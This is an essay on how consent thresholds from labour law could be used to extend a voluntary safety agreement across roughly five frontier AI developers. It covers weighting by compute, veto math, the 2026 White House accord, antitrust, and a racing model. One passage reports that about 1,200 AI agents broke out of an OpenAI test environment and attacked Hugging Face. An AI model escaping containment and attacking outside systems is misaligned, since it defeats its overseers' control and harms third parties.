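# Counting consent in a frontier AI industry of a handful of firms

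## How consent thresholds work and which firms would be counted

Some laws let a government impose a voluntary agreement among part of an industry on the rest of it. Labour law has many examples, in which a minister extends a wage agreement between trade unions and some of the employers in a trade to every employer in that trade. Usually the employers who signed must be "representative", which in most countries means that they account for some minimum share of the industry.

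Frontier AI, the training of general-purpose models near the highest current level of capability, is an industry of about five large firms. Suppose four of them accept a safety rule, such as a requirement that outsiders test every new model before its release, and the fifth refuses. A government that wants to bind all five has to decide whether the consent of four counts as the industry's consent. The four make up 80 percent of the firms, but the consenting share could be very different if officials weighted firms by size, since the fifth might be the largest, or if they counted a sixth and a seventh firm.

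### What extension is for

Extension is the government act that makes a private agreement binding on firms that did not sign it. Hayter and Visser (2018), in *Collective Agreements*, a survey for the International Labour Organization (ILO), trace the practice back more than a century. Employers who paid the agreed wage wanted protection from competitors who did not, and extension spread widely during the depression of the 1930s. The ILO's Recommendation 91 of 1951 lists conditions a country may attach. The agreement should already cover a number of employers and workers that the authorities consider "sufficiently representative", one of the parties should request the extension, and the firms and workers it would newly bind should have a chance to comment. The Recommendation sets no percentage, but most countries have set their own, rarely below 50%.

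A representativeness threshold is the minimum share of an industry that must have agreed before an agreement can be extended to the rest. It serves partly as evidence that enough of the people who will have to live with the agreement took part in negotiating it. It also protects outside firms from having terms imposed on them by a minority of their rivals. Critics object that extension lets large enterprises impose terms on smaller ones and keep newcomers out of the market. In a 2016 study of Portugal cited by Hayter and Visser, Hijzen and Martins found that extension hurt employment at firms outside the employers' associations in the years after the financial crisis. They blamed the associations' lack of representativeness.

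Free-riding is another problem. Signatories spend time and money complying with a safety rule, and a holdout (a firm on the list that refuses to sign) can use the delay to release its own model first. The ILO's 1951 papers described the equivalent problem with wages as a kind of "social dumping", perhaps unintentional. Extending the rule to holdouts removes their advantage, and firms should sign more readily if they know that the rule will also bind their competitors once consent reaches the threshold.

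Proving consent and protecting outsiders are reasons for a high threshold, while preventing free-riding is a reason for a low one, because every added point makes it easier for a holdout to avoid being bound. Portugal's experience suggests that the level matters a good deal. Until 2011 it had no threshold and routinely extended agreements. From 2012 an employers' association had to represent half of the employees in its sector, and extensions almost stopped. They recovered somewhat after a reform lowered the figure to 30% for sectors dominated by small firms. Portugal was also in a debt crisis then, and its lenders wanted fewer extensions, so the threshold was probably not the only cause.

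Employers negotiate wage agreements with unions, whose interests are opposed to theirs, whereas an AI safety agreement of the kind supposed here would be negotiated only among developers. Their signatures would show that they can live with the rule, but would be little evidence that it protects anybody else. Several labour laws require a separate finding that extension is in the public interest, and the case for requiring one is stronger when only one side of the market has negotiated.

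### Electorate, weight and level

Every threshold involves three separate choices. The electorate is the list of firms whose consent counts, which determines the denominator of the share. The weight is how much each firm's consent counts, which can be equal for every firm or based on compute, revenue or users. The level is the share that the signatories must reach. In Dutch labour law, for example, the electorate is the employers within the agreement's scope, and the weight is the number of people they employ. The level is 60%, or 55% in special cases, and the minister can set it lower on grounds of public interest.

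How firms are weighted can decide the outcome by itself. Ireland's Industrial Relations Act of 1946 required the parties to an agreement to be representative, but left room for argument about how to measure it. According to an answer in the records of the Irish parliament, the Oireachtas (2012), this led to controversy because a group of employers could employ most of the workers in a sector, and so be representative by employment, while being only a minority of its firms.

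Switzerland counts both workers and firms. The firms in the employers' association must employ more than half of the workers in the sector and make up half of its firms. The rules also require half of the workers to belong to unions, but the authorities do not apply this condition. The dual test protects small firms from a few large ones and large firms from many small ones, but an agreement can fail on either count. The Swiss waive the count of firms where a commission finds substandard wages and the agreement covers small and medium-sized companies. Eurofound (2017), the EU's research agency for working conditions, lists membership, organisational density and election results among the other measures that national laws use.

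In labour law, the number of employees is an obvious way to weight firms, because wage agreements concern employees and employees are easy to count. AI safety has no equally natural weight. Compute comes closest to measuring what a firm could build next, and the number of users comes closest to measuring how many people its present models reach. Revenue is easier to audit but doesn't measure either very well.

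### Counting with five firms

One signature moves a count of firms by a quarter of a percentage point in a trade with 400 employers, but by 20 points in a trade with five. If each of *n* firms counts equally and the rule asks for at least a share *q*, the number of signatures needed is *n* × *q*, rounded up to a whole firm. With five firms, a majority requires three signatures, any threshold from just over 60% to 80% requires four, and anything higher requires all five. Thresholds of two-thirds, 70%, three-quarters and 80% therefore have the same effect.

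Small differences in drafting can matter just as much. With five firms, "at least 60%" requires three signatures and "more than 60%" requires four. In the 400-firm trade, the two phrases also differ by one firm, but the difference would be negligible.

The same steps determine who can block extension. At 80%, no single firm can block it, but any two can. Above 80%, every firm has a sole veto, because the others cannot reach the threshold without it. As long as each firm counts as one, any threshold gives a sole veto either to every firm or to none.

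Weighting the votes changes this, because a firm has a sole veto whenever its share of the total weight is larger than 100% minus the threshold. With a threshold of 80%, a firm needs more than 20%, which is also the average share of five firms. Unless all five shares are equal, at least one firm is above that average and so has a sole veto, whatever the weights are based on. A legislator who wants to avoid this has to lower the threshold or cap the largest share.

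Slovakia gives some idea of what a veto does in practice. It had one from 2010 to 2013, though the veto belonged to employers' representatives on an official committee rather than to one company. Hayter and Visser record significant use of extension up to 2009, none in the years of the veto, and a revival afterwards.

Changing which firms are counted can turn a large majority into a minority. If four of five firms sign, 80% have consented. Adding one firm that does not sign lowers the share to 67%, adding two lowers it to 57%, and on a list of nine the same four firms make up 44%.

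Some countries avoid these jumps by not setting a numerical threshold. Germany dropped its 50% requirement in 2015 and now asks whether the agreement is of "overriding importance". This allows extension where a majority cannot be reached because of features of the industry, such as many scattered small businesses. A fixed threshold is cruder but harder to manipulate. With only five developers, an official with discretion would be ruling on companies known by name, some of which may be government suppliers, and either approval or refusal would look like a favour to one of them.

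### The developers of late 2026

The five firms in the opening example come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), a set of estimates from a research group that tracks trends in AI. They are OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI, formerly xAI. The list is sensible, but Epoch AI did not compile it to decide whose consent should count. In *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026), the group says it believes these five had the most computing capacity in 2025–2026. It adds that the coverage largely reflects how far its research has got, because its staff know the US industry better. In principle, the leading Chinese laboratories also fall within its scope.

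| Developer | Home | What complicates its place on the list |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | United States | Rents nearly all of its computing capacity |
| Google DeepMind | United States (part of Google) | Uses only a part of its parent's chips |
| Anthropic | United States | Rents nearly all of its capacity, some of it from SpaceX |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | United States (part of Meta) | Uses only a part of its parent's chips |
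| SpaceXAI | United States (part of SpaceX) | Its parent rents capacity to Anthropic and Google |
| Microsoft | United States | Supplies computing to other developers and also trains its own models |
| Amazon | United States | Supplies computing to other developers and also trains its own models |
| Mistral | France | Publishes the trained parameters of many of its models |
| Leading Chinese developers, among them Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba | China | Publish many strong models; a US or EU rule may not reach them at home |

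Counting signatures assumes that each firm decides for itself. But if one firm on the list depends on another for rented training chips, the supplier can put pressure on it that vote shares don't measure. Whether any supplier would do so is a guess, but five signatures may represent fewer than five independent decisions.

Whether the Chinese developers would be counted depends on what the list is meant to capture. Several of them release open-weight models, whose trained parameters are public, so anyone with the hardware can run or change them. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, the best open-weight model on its index of cyber capabilities, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, matches the closed models of six to seven months earlier. That gap is small enough for such models to matter for a safety rule. A list based on revenue would be much less likely to include these firms, since China's six leading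 AI companies together earn about a tenth of the AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic.

### How statutes would draw the list

Legislators have already defined frontier developers for other purposes, and a government could use one of their definitions to decide which firms' consent to count. Most definitions begin with training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication of numbers with a decimal point. A cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100s, a common type of AI chip, running at 40% of its peak speed would need roughly a month to perform 10²⁶ FLOP (a one followed by 26 zeros) and about three days to perform 10²⁵. Training compute applies to a single model, whereas Epoch AI estimates the size of a firm's computing fleet.

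| Definition | Training compute | Money | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: model presumed to pose systemic risk | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | None | In force |
| California's SB 53: "large frontier developer" | More than 10²⁶ operations | Over $500 million in revenue in the previous year | In force |
| FRONTIER Act: "large frontier developer" | More than 10²⁶ operations | Over 36 months, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending | Bill |
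| FRONTIER Act: "very large frontier developer" | More than 10²⁶ operations | Over 36 months, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI development spending | Bill |

The European figure is a rebuttable presumption set at a tenth of the American thresholds, so it would put more firms on the list. California's pair of tests has been copied, or at least closely matched, elsewhere. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) describes a Utah bill, HB 286, that combined 10²⁶ operations with revenue of at least $500 million a year and died in the state Senate after the White House objected.

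The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, a bill for federal oversight of frontier models, has the most elaborate definitions of these. The printed text garbles the exponent in the compute threshold for a frontier model, but a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), one of the two lead sponsors, confirms that the threshold is 10²⁶ operations. A frontier developer is any entity in interstate or foreign commerce that has trained such a model or begun to. The bill would require large developers to publish a safety framework and hire an outside auditor every year, and a licensed verification body would also assess very large ones. The sponsors have few firms in mind. In a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, the other lead sponsor, a colleague refers to "the handful of companies" that build the most powerful models.

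Using these tiers to decide whose consent counts would produce some odd results. The revenue test covers gross revenue, including that of affiliates, so Amazon's retail sales would help it qualify, and only the compute and spending tests would measure whether it is a serious AI developer. The compute total includes any later fine-tuning or other substantial modification that a developer applies to an earlier model. On one reading, a firm that adapts somebody else's open-weight model is credited with the compute of the original training run, which puts it on the list. Membership could also change often, because the bill requires revenue and spending to be reassessed on the first day of each month.

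The bill would also let a Commerce Department official raise, but not lower, the compute and money thresholds to keep the definitions in line with catastrophic risk. Such updates are routine in a regulatory statute, but in a consent rule they would change the count. Suppose four of five firms, or 80%, have signed, and a higher spending threshold then removes the smallest signatory. The share falls to three of four, or 75%, which no longer satisfies a rule requiring 80%, even though no firm has withdrawn its consent.

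None of the American figures in the FRONTIER Act is settled. A discussion draft of June 2026 had a single tier at $500 million of annual revenue (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*, 2026). The two-tier bill, H.R. 9925, followed on 23 July and was referred to two House committees the same day (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), citing Politico, reports that by 1 December Trahan was reworking the bill and might advance it without Obernolte. She had released an outline on 19 November but no full text by 29 November (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). H.R. 9925 will lapse with the outgoing Congress in January 2027 unless it becomes law before then.

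These definitions all determine who must obey, but none measures agreement. A government that used one to decide which firms' consent counts would still have to choose how to weight each firm and how much consent to require. The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, gave the European Commission a power close to extension. The Commission could give a code of practice general validity across the Union, but the provision set no minimum share of developers that had to sign first.

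## The White House accord and the 2026 plans for an industry standards body

The United States has no equivalent of that European power, but it now has the sort of agreement such a power would apply to. On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page set of voluntary safety controls. The heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic had already proposed more ambitious plans.

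### From July to December 2026

In July Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed an AI body modelled on FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority. FINRA writes and enforces rules for more than 3,000 American brokerage firms, whose fees fund it. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, oversees FINRA and approves its rules. The law generally requires brokers who deal with the public to join, so FINRA doesn't need a consent threshold. Congress would have to pass a similar law before an AI version could bind developers that chose not to join.

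In early August the White House called in OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others to clear up confusion about how it planned to regulate frontier models. Smaller laboratories were unhappy that officials were keeping the rules private, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026).

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published his own plan, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), on 12 September. He argued that companies should slow the improvement of their models so that safety work can keep up. His first step is for each company to give outside evaluators lasting access of the kind its employees have. Anthropic committed to this immediately, and Amodei called on governments to require it of other frontier companies. The second step is for companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and limits on the speed of development.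 The third is for democratic governments to seek agreement with authoritarian ones.

Amodei left the content of the second step fairly open. As an example, the law firm Holland & Knight says companies might agree that once a model can exploit software vulnerabilities by itself at a stated success rate, it must pass certain alignment tests before anyone develops it further. They could also agree to limit the computing power used in training, or the use of AI systems to improve AI systems.

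Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Hassabis, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI expressed support. Altman promised to admit evaluators as well. President Trump rejected a slowdown. The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called the plan an attempt to keep China out of the governance of AI.

The accord that Trump and the six companies signed two and a half weeks later sets no limit on speed. The Western Journal printed most of the text in *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Each company promises to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, especially regarding cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor assesses it independently, and a board committee receives reports from both.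 The signatories also agree to meet to set standards and accept that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations."

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is not binding in any other way. The companies were already taking some of its steps or had already promised to, according to WBOI's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Business Standard points out in *US AI accord* that the text names no common auditor or testing method, so two signatories could both comply while hiring auditors of very different strictness.

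Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have also reportedly been planning a standards body among themselves. Those three are exactly 60% of the five large American developers, so they would meet a threshold of "at least 60%" but not one of "more than 60%".

On 30 November 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* set out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI systems building their own successors without people), and pacing of the frontier in general. Anthropic has taken first steps towards following them voluntarily.

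Three days later the White House brought the accord's signatories together to set dates. CNA (2026) reported that each company is to have an internal team and an outside auditor by 31 December 2026, and to announce by then how it will implement its controls. By 31 January 2027 the companies are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and they "will aim" to have their board committees meet to review compliance. The dates make it possible to say that a signatory has broken its word, although it would risk little beyond embarrassment.

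The plans differ most in how they treat a firm that wants no part in them.

| Plan | Who takes part | Position of a firm that stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Hassabis's body on the FINRA model | Frontier developers | Could not lawfully stay out if Congress copied FINRA's compulsory membership; otherwise free |
| Amodei's embedded evaluators | Anthropic, then OpenAI | Free unless a government requires it to match them |
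| Amodei's joint standards and speed limits | Frontier companies in democratic countries | Free to overtake the others unless a government binds it |
| White House accord | Six signatories | No duty |
| Reported standards body | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic | No duty unless a government adopts the standards |
| Amodei's principles for a statute | Every company the statute covers | Bound without having consented |

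### Six of six, or five of thirteen

The accord's preamble refers to "every company that is training and deploying frontier models", but only six companies made the promises. If Congress let an official extend the accord to the rest once enough of the industry had signed, the official would first need a list of the companies in the industry.

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta wrote after the signing that the leaders of "every major American lab" had committed themselves. By that count consent is complete, since all five large American developers signed. But Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* lists others who came to the White House that day and did not sign, among them Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon. Both companies train models, as do Mistral in France and DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu (now Z.ai), Alibaba and Xiaomi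 in China.

| Electorate | Signed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The six signatories | 6 of 6 | 100% |
| The six, Microsoft and Amazon | 6 of 8 | 75% |
| Those eight, Mistral and the five Chinese developers | 6 of 14 | 43% |
| The same fourteen without Nvidia | 5 of 13 | 38% |

The case for leaving out Nvidia is that it mainly sells chips, so it would be voting as a supplier. It trains some models of its own, but a duty to audit frontier models burdens it much less than it burdens OpenAI, so its signature is weak evidence that developers can tolerate the rule. A limit on training compute would instead affect Nvidia by reducing demand for its chips.

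The calculation counts a firm that refused the same way as one that nobody asked. Nadella at least attended the meeting. A Chinese developer probably never saw a draft, but it lowers the share as much as an American company that read the text and rejected it. An official could count only firms that were formally invited to sign, but then whoever sent the invitations would control the result.

If Microsoft and Amazon signed, the accord would have 8 of 14 firms (57%), or 7 of 13 without Nvidia (54%), a majority on either list without any foreign signatures. A two-thirds threshold would require 10 of 14 or 9 of 13. Even if Mistral also signed, both counts would be one short, and the last signature would have to come from China. Somebody could therefore easily block an extension by adding names to the list. Whether a US rule should depend on firms it may be unable to reach is a separate problem.

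Mergers also complicate the list. CNA lists SpaceX, xAI's parent, among the companies at the December meeting, while the accord names xAI. Either way it counts as one firm, but it would be a far larger one if firms were weighted by revenue.

### Whether a threshold is the right tool

Supporters of extension can point to the firms' expertise. In July 2026 about 1,200 AI agents broke out of a test environment at OpenAI, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models. Most were running an internal research model. People who work with such systems know which controls failed and which ones are practical, and a legislature would have to get much of that knowledge from them anyway. If several competitors independently find a control workable, an official has some reason to believe that it is.

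Private rules are also quicker to change. The companies signed the accord less than three months after the Hugging Face incident, and nine weeks later they had dates for carrying it out, while the FRONTIER Act may lapse without a vote. A statute written around today's test methods could be out of date by the time it takes effect, but companies that already meet to set standards can revise them. However, the companies could agree on the accord quickly because it left most of the hard choices open. Choosing a test that every model must pass, and deciding what happens to a model that fails, would take longer.

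Consent should also make compliance easier. A company that helped draft a requirement cannot credibly claim later that it is impossible to meet, and it will have staff who understand the rule's purpose. This is one of the more convincing reasons in labour law for building on private agreements, and it may apply to AI companies that have already promised audits.

There is some evidence against relying on voluntary cooperation. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, welcomed the promises by Anthropic and OpenAI to admit embedded evaluators, but reports that the laboratories are not giving them the full access an employee would have. He writes that even well-meaning companies have trade secrets to protect, and that full access is expensive and a nuisance. He also thinks an unwilling company could probably game a written risk assessment. These are one commentator's judgements, not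 an audit, but the access problem he reports arose at companies that had volunteered to admit evaluators.

Opponents of a threshold can point out that it comes from labour relations, where a minister cannot consult 400 employers separately. The signatures of those who employ most of the workers are a reasonable guide to what the whole trade can bear. With only five developers, an official can telephone all of them. If one refuses, finding out whether it has a sound technical objection or just wants to release its next model sooner is more useful than counting the other four.

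A count is also easier to manipulate when there are few companies to organise. Suppose five companies want credit for supporting a strict rule but would rather not obey it. If the threshold is above 80%, four could sign and one refuse, and none would be bound. The company that refused would take the blame, but the other four would benefit. Such a scheme would hardly be possible in a trade with hundreds of employers. Nothing suggests that the accord's signatories have done this.

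Incumbents could also vote to impose costs on their rivals. An external auditor, an internal oversight team and an independent board committee cost money whether a developer has ten million users or a billion. OpenAI and Google can spread that expense over enormous revenues, while a newer company has to pay it before earning much. The discontent that Nolan reported in August shows that smaller laboratories already felt shut out of rule-making. An exemption for small firms would help with the cost, but a small firm with a very capable model may be just as dangerous as a large one.

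The public has no vote in any of these counts. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, quoted by WBOI, objected that the costs of unsafe decisions fall on "the American people", and called for liability and regulation instead. Unanimous consent among developers would not answer this objection. Senator Elizabeth Warren responded to the accord by calling self-regulation "a recipe for disaster", according to Common Dreams' *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'* (2026).

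A legislature can avoid the problem by regulating five firms directly. The FRONTIER Act's audit requirement would not depend on any developer's agreement, and Amodei argues for a statute of broadly this type in his second essay. In passages quoted by thezvi, he says that a federal law should mainly be a floor that states can exceed, and that complying with it should not protect a company from lawsuits. He adds that nobody should trust large technology companies to regulate themselves as a complete solution. This is telling because he heads a signatory, although a company that expects to meet a legal standard more cheaply than its rivals might say the same.

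On balance, the opponents have the better case where Congress can act. Expertise and speed come from consulting the firms and letting an agency update technical standards, and a statute can provide for both without requiring a minimum number of signatures. The threshold is more useful where legislators agree that a rule should exist but cannot agree on its content. It then lets an official adopt the industry's text without choosing every detail, and prevents the official from adopting a text that only one favoured company supports.

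### The cartel charge

An agreement among competitors to slow down looks much like a cartel, and a class action made that accusation in September 2026. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A private plaintiff who proves injury from such an agreement can recover three times the damages.

The agreement's legality depends largely on how a court classifies it. Holland & Knight explain that some types, including price-fixing and bare agreements to restrict output, are illegal *per se*, meaning that the court does not consider their actual effects. Courts judge others under the "rule of reason", weighing benefits to competition against harms. A pact to delay more capable models could count as an output restriction, in which case a good motive would probably not make it legal.

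The firm cites two Supreme Court decisions that show the defendants might get little sympathy. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap work would endanger the public. The Court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), lawyers who represented poor defendants jointly stopped taking cases until their fees went up. The Court found the boycott illegal *per se*, even though many people thought the lawyers deserved the increase.

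One of several replies open to the companies is that the accord concerns monitoring, audits and board oversight, and leaves each signatory free to release as many models as it likes, as fast as it likes. That is a good defence of the accord, but it does not cover the joint speed limits in Amodei's second step. Holland & Knight similarly say that a court would treat companies that invest jointly in safety research and set their own timetables much more favourably than companies that promise one another to go slowly.

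Another reply is that some of the plans need no agreement. Anthropic can admit evaluators on its own, and so can OpenAI. Where companies must coordinate, Amodei openly asks for government mediation or an antitrust waiver. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act offers some antitrust protection for joint research and standard-setting, but Holland & Knight thinks a pacing agreement would still need government involvement and possibly new legislation.

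Extending the agreement to firms that did not sign it weakens the legal case that it is a cartel, because companies that obey a public rule are in a safer position than companies that obey a private bargain, provided that Congress has clearly authorised the rule. But extension makes the economic worry more serious. Cartels often collapse because an outsider, or a member that cheats, sells what the others are holding back. An official who extends the agreement binds the outsiders too, and then punishes cheating at public expense. This is the agreement's main advantage over a voluntary pledge if it really prevents accidents, but if it mostly protects the lead of the firms that wrote it, the government has made a cartel more durable than its members could have managed alone. Counting signatures cannot distinguish the two cases, because firms would sign either agreement.

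### A model with three laboratories

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, tries to quantify how much is lost when only some developers hold back. His model has three identical laboratories and covers what he calls the takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate the engineering of machine learning and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field.

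Each laboratory divides its computing power between serving customers, making models more capable and making them safer. The safety share is fixed at 5%, so each laboratory chooses only how to split the rest. Putting more into capability brings it to the end of the period sooner and improves its odds of winning a commercial prize. In the baseline, a one-year head start multiplies its odds against a rival by 2.5. But moving faster also leaves less time to accumulate safety knowledge, and a catastrophe at any laboratory wipes out what all three have at stake.

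Gan then asks how much a month of delay must reduce the danger before a laboratory will accept it. He measures danger as cumulative hazard, the monthly rates of catastrophe added up over the period. For one of *N* racing laboratories, the required reduction is

*N* × *r* + *κ* × (*N* − 1) × *π*

where *r* is the monthly discount rate, *κ* is the advantage that an earlier arrival gives in the contest, and *π* is the prize's share of everything the laboratories stand to gain. The first term contains *N* because each laboratory counts only its own share of the hazard it creates. With three laboratories and Gan's values (*r* = 0.25%, *κ* = 0.075, *π* = 0.5), the first term is 0.75% and the second 7.5%, which makes about 8.3% a month. Under a common rule that sets one pace for everybody, nobody can overtake and the industry counts the whole hazard. The requirement falls to *r*, or 0.25%, about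 a thirty-third as much.

| Baseline scenario | Compute spent on capability | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| All three race | 50% | 75% |
| One slows to 0.06%, two respond | 35% at each of the other two | 57% |
| A common rule holds all three to 0.06% | 0.06% | 6% |

The three laboratories get through the period in 18 months if they race and in 69 months under the common rule. If only one adopts the slow pace, the others slow down only partly, and the industry gets 27% of the risk reduction that the common rule would bring. Milder restraint gives similar results. A single laboratory that cuts its capability share to 10% achieves 30% of what the same limit would achieve if it bound all three.

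Gan correctly concludes that one laboratory's restraint achieves much less than a common rule. But one laboratory is only a third of the industry in his model, so 27% to 30% is not far below its proportional share. Restraint by one company therefore helps somewhat in the model, though it leaves most of the danger in place. A consent threshold matters most when two laboratories have signed and the third has not, which is the situation between the last two rows.

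The accord does nothing to slow the race in this model, because every signatory still gains as much as before from being early. Audits can make development safer, but the laboratories use part of the improvement to go faster. If every laboratory had to spend 25% of its compute on safety, those racing would put the rest into capability, and the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 54%. Adding a common rule on pace would lower it to about 4%. If the accord's four layers became law, or were extended to every developer in the world, each company would still choose its own speed.

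In the baseline, two racing laboratories would put 11% of their compute into capability, three would put in 50%, and four or five would put in the maximum of 95%. This gives some support to counting later entrants, because their arrival changes how existing firms behave. The result depends on Gan's assumption that extra laboratories do not in themselves add to the hazard if all keep the same pace. If each brings its own hazard, individual laboratories may slow down as the field grows, although the total risk still rises in the cases he calculates.

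None of these percentages is a forecast. The 75% starting risk comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumed that racing laboratories spend half their compute on capability, then chose the strength of the contest to produce that share. With a starting risk of 25%, the common rule lowers the risk to about 4%, a gain of 21 percentage points instead of 69. If the starting risk is below roughly 12%, or the takeoff is shorter than about 13 months, no strength of contest makes laboratories race at the assumed pace. Surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5% to 10%, though Gan argues that the risk in a full-speed takeoff should be higher than such general estimates. He holds each laboratory's spending shares constant throughout the period, and leaves out customer revenue and any harm to people outside the industry.

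Gan's model treats the laboratories as identical, which is its most important simplification for a consent rule. Its baseline figures and payoff formula imply that each laboratory can expect about 3.3 times as much under the common rule as from racing. All three would therefore sign if they knew that the rule would bind the others, but each would then be tempted to break it. Such an industry needs enforcement but not a consent threshold, because no laboratory holds out. Real developers differ in computing power, revenue and distance from the frontier. A company with a long lead is more likely than its rivals to win the prize, and may prefer racing to a rule that lets them catch up.

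## Five laboratories counted by number, compute, revenue and users

With equal votes, a company that prefers racing cannot by itself block a decision that needs four of five votes, however large the company is. If officials weight the votes by size, it may be able to block the decision alone, and someone has to measure each company's size.

### Shares of compute

Epoch AI measures each laboratory's computing capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same rated speed. Its latest estimates, published in September 2026, cover the capacity each laboratory had at the end of December 2025 for research, training and serving customers.

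| Developer | H100-equivalents (median) | 90% range | Share of the five | Has a sole veto if the threshold is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 28.4% | 71.6% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 25.8% | 74.2% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 19.4% | 80.6% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 16.3% | 83.7% |
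| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 10.0% | 90.0% |

The medians add up to 6,127,000. Each figure in the last column is 100% minus the developer's own share. No developer could block a decision alone at a two-thirds threshold, but raising it to three-quarters would let OpenAI and Google DeepMind each do so. With equal votes, the same change would have no effect.

A legislator might want a dual test, such as four of the five firms and two-thirds of their combined compute. On these medians the compute requirement is redundant, because any four firms have at least 71.6% of the compute. It would matter if the law required only three firms, because only two of the ten possible trios have two-thirds of the compute: OpenAI and Google DeepMind with either Anthropic or Meta.

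### Counting decisive positions

A firm's share of the compute is a poor guide to its influence on the result. The Banzhaf index measures that influence by counting how often a firm's signature is decisive. Five firms can form 32 possible groups of signatories, including the group with no members. In each group that reaches the threshold, a member holds a decisive position if the group would fall short without it. A firm's index is its number of decisive positions divided by the total for all firms.

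With a threshold of two-thirds of compute, eight groups succeed.

| Signatories | Share of compute | Firms in a decisive position |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic | 73.7% | All three |
| OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta | 70.5% | All three |
| All except SpaceXAI | 90.0% | OpenAI, Google DeepMind |
| All except Meta | 83.7% | OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic |
| All except Anthropic | 80.6% | OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta |
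| All except Google DeepMind | 74.2% | All four |
| All except OpenAI | 71.6% | All four |
| All five | 100% | None |

That makes 22 decisive positions. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have six each, Anthropic and Meta four each, and SpaceXAI two. OpenAI's index is therefore 6 ÷ 22, or 27.3%. The same procedure gives the figures for other thresholds.

| Developer | Share of compute | Index at more than half | Index at two-thirds | Index at 80% |
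|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 28.4% | 28.6% | 27.3% | 28.6% |
| Google DeepMind | 25.8% | 28.6% | 27.3% | 28.6% |
| Anthropic | 19.4% | 14.3% | 18.2% | 14.3% |
| Meta | 16.3% | 14.3% | 18.2% | 14.3% |
| SpaceXAI | 10.0% | 14.3% | 9.1% | 14.3% |

When the rule requires more than half of the compute, 16 groups succeed. There are 28 decisive positions, eight for each of the two largest firms and four for each of the others. Anthropic has almost twice as much compute as SpaceXAI but no more influence. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have a majority between them. If only one of them signs, it needs any two of the three smaller firms to sign too.

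The index gives the same percentages at 80% as at a simple majority, because it measures how the firms divide whatever influence there is and doesn't measure how hard agreement is to reach. At 80%, only four of the 32 groups succeed, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind can each veto a decision alone, which no firm can do at a simple majority. For a legislator who mainly fears a holdout, the veto thresholds are a better starting point than the index.

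The index also treats every group as equally likely to form. Two laboratories that share a supplier or a view of the risks may nearly always vote the same way, which would give them more power as a pair than the table shows. With equal votes, each firm's index is 20% at any threshold.

### Vetoes created by measurement error

Google DeepMind's median is less precise than it looks because it is the product of several estimates. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) starts with the 4.98 million H100-equivalents that Google probably owned at the end of 2025 and assumes that 69% of them were installed and running. About half of the running chips served Google's cloud business, and the rest did other work. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind accounted for 35% of the cloud half, mainly by serving Gemini models to businesses, and 57% of the other half. That gives DeepMind about 46% of the running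 chips, with a plausible range of 32% to 67%.

This uncertainty is large enough to affect whether Google DeepMind has a veto. If it had 2,549,000 H100-equivalents, the top of its range, and the other four were at their medians, its share would be 35.9%. The others, with 64.1%, could not reach a two-thirds majority without it. It would gain this veto at 2,272,000 H100-equivalents, well inside its range. If the error follows a lognormal curve, the lopsided bell shape that Epoch AI uses for many of its inputs, the chance that Google DeepMind was above that point is about one in ten.

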